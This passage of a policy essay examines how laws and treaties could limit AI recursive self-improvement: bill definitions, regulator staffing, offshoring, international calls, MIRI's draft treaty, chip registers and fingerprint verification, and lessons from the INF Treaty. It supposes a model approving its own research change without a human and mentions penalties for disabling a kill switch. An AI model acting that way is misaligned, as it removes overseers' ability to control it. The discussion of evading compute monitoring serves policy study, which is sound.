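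California's computing cap would raise a different problem, because legislators would have to specify which computing counts as self-improvement. Suppose the limit is 20% of a company's computing power, and a model uses 1% to write and test code for its successor, whose training run then uses 60%. The company is far below the cap if only the writing and testing count, but it has used three times its allowance if the whole training run counts because AI wrote some of the code. The choice of definition would matter more than whether the cap was 15% or 25%.

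If the engineer were away and the model approved its own change, Khanna's ban would apply much more clearly. The answers for SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would stay the same, because they deal with risks, incidents and releases, not with who approves a research step. A legislator who mainly wants to keep people in the process would have to write that requirement separately.

### Writing a definition that courts can use

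American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, so a definition of RSI has to be clear enough to use in a prosecution as well as in research. Khanna's criminal penalties mostly avoid this problem because they cover fairly specific acts, such as disabling a kill switch. A penalty for "allowing recursive self-improvement" would be much easier to challenge.

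Defining a dangerous system by its abilities is also difficult. Sanders and Casar's definition includes any system that could easily be modified to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that this covers models already on sale, since they write software and prove theorems better than most people. The companies would reply that the models still fail at many things people find easy. A law meant to prevent a future danger would then begin with a dispute over whether it had banned existing products.

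Lawmakers would probably do better to attach duties to events that leave a record, such as starting a large training run or first using a new model for research. They could then let a regulator decide which of these events needed approval and update the list as methods changed. This would give officials considerable discretion, so the law would need a right of appeal and a deadline for each decision.

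### Staff to enforce the rules

Any of these regulators would need people who understood the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks (weeks of work by one person). Assessing five companies four times a year would take

$$5\times4\times27.5=550$$

person-weeks, which is about 12 full-time employees if each works 46 weeks a year. A government could easily afford that many. It would find it harder to recruit them, because the companies it regulates want to hire the same people and can offer them shares.

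These 12 people could measure how quickly AI was improving, but they could not read every change to the training code, which even the companies' own engineers struggle to do. Evaluators inside a company would have to focus on a few important steps, such as a change to the safety tests.

Auditors' independence also depends on who employs them. Under Khanna's bill, auditors would report directly to the agency. The White House has instead told companies to hire their own, which gives auditors a reason to soften their findings if they depend on a client for next year's contract. Paying auditors with public money, or from a compulsory fee that the regulator collected and distributed, would reduce this conflict of interest. Becker told reporters that the cost of independent evaluation under his bill was still undecided.

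### Moving the work abroad

Opponents of national limits argue that companies would move their research to a country without such limits. A developer can copy a model's weights to a foreign data centre far more easily than a drug company can move a factory. Mayer Brown notes that a January 2025 rule extended American export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

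Governments still have some power over a company that moves abroad. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which rely on American technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop users in restricted countries from evading export controls by renting such chips remotely in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The government could use similar controls against American companies that leave to avoid regulation, though the rule was not meant for them. A country can also bar a company from selling its products there, as the EU can under the AI Act. Many researchers would also not want to move their families so that their employer could avoid an inspection.

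California is in a weaker position than the federal government because a company could move its research to Texas and keep its American chips, customers and most of its staff. Bonta argues that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, but a strict state law would give the industry a reason to leave. A federal law would remove that reason, though it could not bind a developer that had always worked in China.

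### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

The last objection is that expensive rules favor large companies, which can afford lawyers, audits and insurance that a new competitor cannot. Khanna's bill would require companies to have extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. A hypothetical $50 million policy would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it brought in $50 billion, but all of it if it brought in $50 million. A licensing agency might also come to rely on the established companies for information and staff.

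The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. SB 53 does this through its revenue threshold, the FRONTIER Act has tiers, and Becker says his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Rules like these burden the leaders and could help their competitors catch up. They also leave a gap, because a small company may be willing to take risks that a large one would not. Richard Socher's company Recursive, which works on self-improving AI, would probably be exempt from a rule based only on revenue. A lawmaker could exempt small companies from most paperwork and still require developers of any size to get approval before running self-improvement without human involvement.

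Contrary to what this objection might suggest, the leading companies have not all been asking for the strictest rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. He suspected that business interests had won. If he is right, the companies' influence is more likely to produce a weak law that satisfies the demand for regulation than a strict one that shuts out newcomers.

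## What an international agreement could enforce

An American ban on self-improvement would leave developers in China free to carry on. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, they would reach the point where American companies stopped within about a year, going by Amodei's estimate of the American lead. It might take them longer, because they learn partly from American models and want American chips. But a government that expects to lose its lead has an incentive not to stop.

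An agreement between governments would need five parts. It must define what is forbidden in terms that every party interprets the same way. It needs a trigger, such as a date or a test result. Each government must be able to check the others' compliance without trusting them. The parties also need an agreed response to breaches, preferably a graded one, because a government whose only remedy is to leave the treaty will hesitate to complain about small breaches. Lastly, they need a way to lift the limit. Requiring unanimity would let one country keep the limit in place forever if the vote is on lifting it, or end it if the vote is on renewing it.

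### What governments have been asked to accept

On 21 September 2026, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint appeal by national leaders and ministers that makes three requests.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
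2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders' text never mentions self-improvement. Their third request comes closest to asking for a limit on it, since one of the thresholds could concern AI's ability to do AI research, but crossing that threshold would only lead to a meeting. Testing before deployment would also miss models that companies use only internally.

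The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, together with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. None of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in a signatory country. The signatories still have some influence, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

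In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Chinese AI company Z.ai has also signed. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but leave the choice of red lines to diplomats and scientists. As of early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

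In July 2026 a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts issued the Rome Declaration, which Clarke (2026) describes in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They want to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless people can monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them. This is narrower than Türk's request for an immediate limit, because it would allow full automation once somebody had built a reliable way to stop it.

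The heads of the companies took their own warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman told the members that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He and Amodei asked countries to set safeguards and ensure that no single company or country controlled the technology. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to set common standards for testing, and to work out how to verify what a model can do. Eleven days earlier, he had proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators. An agreement could turn this into on-site inspection, but the inspectors would need a right of entry that the company could not withdraw.

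On 9 November a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive findings. The companies also accept independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it.

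### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposes both a pause and a new international body. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to impose a new global governance structure. President Trump cites the race with China. He told reporters in September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted it to stay there because "whoever wins AI, wins".

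China's government also criticised the calls for pacing. Amodei wrote in his first pacing essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Beijing called this kind of argument "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. At the UN, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a technological clique and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models.

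The Chinese criticism is aimed at a slowdown designed to keep America ahead and does not rule out a limit that binds both countries equally. Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But China's preference for open models would make any limit harder to enforce. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can keep improving it, and no government can recall the copies.

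During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither side has committed to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

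BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding from Shenzhen on 19 November, though Trump said that he and Xi had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, saying that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

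An incident channel is much less than a treaty, but it could be useful if each of the two countries would stop if it trusted the other to stop. A frank report of a dangerous failure would give the other side evidence about the risk. It would also reveal a weakness to a rival, so it is uncertain whether either government will ever send one.

### A draft treaty

Governments have not negotiated an agreement that limits AI self-improvement, but researchers have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is one of the most detailed. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would run inspections.

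The draft mainly limits computing power. It bans any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and any further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ operations. Developers could carry out runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations with approval and monitoring. People could keep using today's models. The halt would begin when the agreement took effect, so it would not need a separate capability trigger.

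To make the limit checkable, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. If each chip sustains about $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, 16 of them would reach $10^{24}$ operations after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times4\times10^{14}}\approx1.6\times10^{8}\text{ seconds},$$

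or about five years. They would reach $10^{22}$ in 18 days. Somebody with an unregistered cluster just below the limit could therefore do small experiments that ought to be monitored, but would need great patience to train a banned model.

If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a permitted training run in five years would match one that today takes well over $10^{26}$ operations, California's threshold. So the draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban would cover new training methods and ways to train a model across many small, scattered clusters. This is the provision that would stop most self-improvement, since an AI system that redesigns its successor's training is doing the prohibited research. It would also forbid much of what university computer science departments do now.

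Parties would first respond to a breach with measures such as sanctions and trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or forcibly stop a project, even in a country that had never joined. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk and, as with any other conditional halt, the parties would have difficulty proving that this condition had been met. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. They accept that the political will did not exist and that new methods of building AI could make the agreement less effective.

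### What can be seen from outside

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. The table assumes the same H100 speed, a 90-day run, and a power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Operations | Chips needed | Power | Legal line at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | MIRI's draft: monitoring begins |
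| $10^{24}$ | 320 | 450 kilowatts | MIRI's draft: training banned |
| $10^{25}$ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | EU: presumed systemic risk |
| $10^{26}$ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | California: main duties begin |

A site that draws 45 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its construction and cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows about its connection. But a site that draws 450 kilowatts uses closer to what a large supermarket does, and newer chips need less power for the same work. Satellites could therefore help a government enforce California's threshold, but not MIRI's.

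For smaller sites, inspectors would have to track the chips. Most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which uses ASML's machines, so an agreement could have officials count the chips as they leave the factory and record each buyer in a register. They would need the same access to China's own chip factories. Even a 1% gap in the register would matter. If the world had 10 million such chips (an invented figure), the 100,000 missing from the register would be enough for three runs of $10^{26}$ operations at once.

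### What needs an inspector or a report from the chip

Nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. The same building can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a successor model the next. Inspectors could enter and check the wiring, since large training runs need very fast connections between chips, or they could require the chips to send records of the computations they run.

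*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such reporting might work. Each chip would periodically record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the company would log every training run, with its data and settings. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random, ask which run produced each fingerprint, and repeat a short part of that run to see whether it produces the same weights. If a company had secretly trained a larger model, some of its chips' fingerprints would not match any run in its log.

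Random checks are quite efficient. If a hidden run uses 2% of a company's chips throughout the period and inspectors examine 150 chips, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty ones is

$$1-0.98^{150}\approx95\%,$$

whether the company owns ten thousand chips or a million. The method depends on chips whose reports their owners cannot falsify. An owner with physical possession of the hardware, and perhaps a national intelligence agency to help, would have plenty of opportunity to try. Until such chips were in general use, inspectors would have to rely more on visits.

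### What is hardest to see

Research into better algorithms leaves much less to inspect. Many experiments are small, and the result may be an idea that fits on one page. A company's internal use of a model is nearly as hard to inspect. An engineer might ask a model to repair the company's billing software in the morning and to rewrite its training code in the afternoon. The chips do the same kind of work for both requests, so an inspector would have to read the requests to tell them apart, and would then also see the company's trade secrets.

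Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, could not publish most of its key evidence. American and Chinese companies would presumably show inspectors from the other country far less than METR saw.

Governments could reduce the problem but not solve it. They could protect whistleblowers, interview researchers in private, or let inspectors run a fixed set of queries on a company's records through software that returns only the answers. They could also limit how much computing power a company uses for experiments, which inspectors can measure better than the content of the research. Even then, a determined government could probably hide a small team with a good idea. It would be much harder to use that idea to train a frontier model in secret, so an agreement that checked only large training runs would still have some value.

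### Counting missiles and counting chips

Rival countries have verified an arms limit before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, when their countries trusted each other very little. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles.

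Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of the missiles it banned and their locations. Inspectors counted the missiles to check the lists, watched their destruction, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10, for a total of 185. The hosts had nine hours to take inspectors to the site they named. That much notice would be a bigger problem for inspections of AI training, because a missile base is hard to remove in nine hours but an engineer can delete a training log in seconds.

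AI chips can be counted much as missiles can, and a register of chips could follow the model of the INF Treaty fairly closely. The comparison is weaker for how the chips are used. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so having even one was a violation. An agreement that let companies keep running their current models would leave them with permitted chips that they could also use for prohibited purposes.

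Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet factory at Votkinsk could still make a long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. To check that it wasn't shipping the banned missile, American inspectors lived beside the factory for years and could X-ray large containers as they came out. This worked because the two missiles differed physically. The same approach may not work for AI training, because permitted and forbidden runs can use identical machines.

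In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia later insisted that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, which would have made it legal. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, and no authority could settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019. An inspector can count missiles, but range has to be estimated from tests, and so does the capability of an AI model. An agreement that set its limit by capability would need someone with the power to settle such disputes.

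Negotiations for the INF Treaty began in 1981 and took six years. If talks on AI began now and took as long, they would finish in late 2032, more than four years after the date by which OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement. Governments have acted faster in emergencies, but an agreement that depended on redesigned chips could hardly be ready in time. A first agreement would therefore have to rely on registers and visits.

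### Who would control the inspectors

A body that knew where every advanced chip was and could order its owner to stop using it would have great power over the world economy. If the United States and China led it, other countries might reasonably see it as a way for those two to stop others from catching up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused similar resentment for decades, because it recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states and forbids the rest from having nuclear weapons. A government might also use inspections to steal secrets. MIRI's draft would let parties act against countries outside the agreement, so a mistaken accusation could start a war.

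The INF Treaty avoided most of this because each side inspected the other and neither handed its weapons to a third party. In an AI agreement with many members, inspectors from several countries could instead report what they found, and a separate body that no single country controlled could decide how to respond. Inspectors could also receive answers about chips and training runs without seeing a company's data. An agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would be harder to turn into permanent control, but also easier to end.

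Leaving self-improvement unrestricted could also concentrate power in whichever company or country achieved it first. Whether enforcement would be more dangerous than that depends on what officials would have to monitor. Counting chips in a few hundred large data centres would intrude on little besides commercial secrets. A ban on research would be much more dangerous, because officials could enforce it only by knowing what scientists are working on and whom they tell. But a limit on computing power alone would probably work for only a few years.
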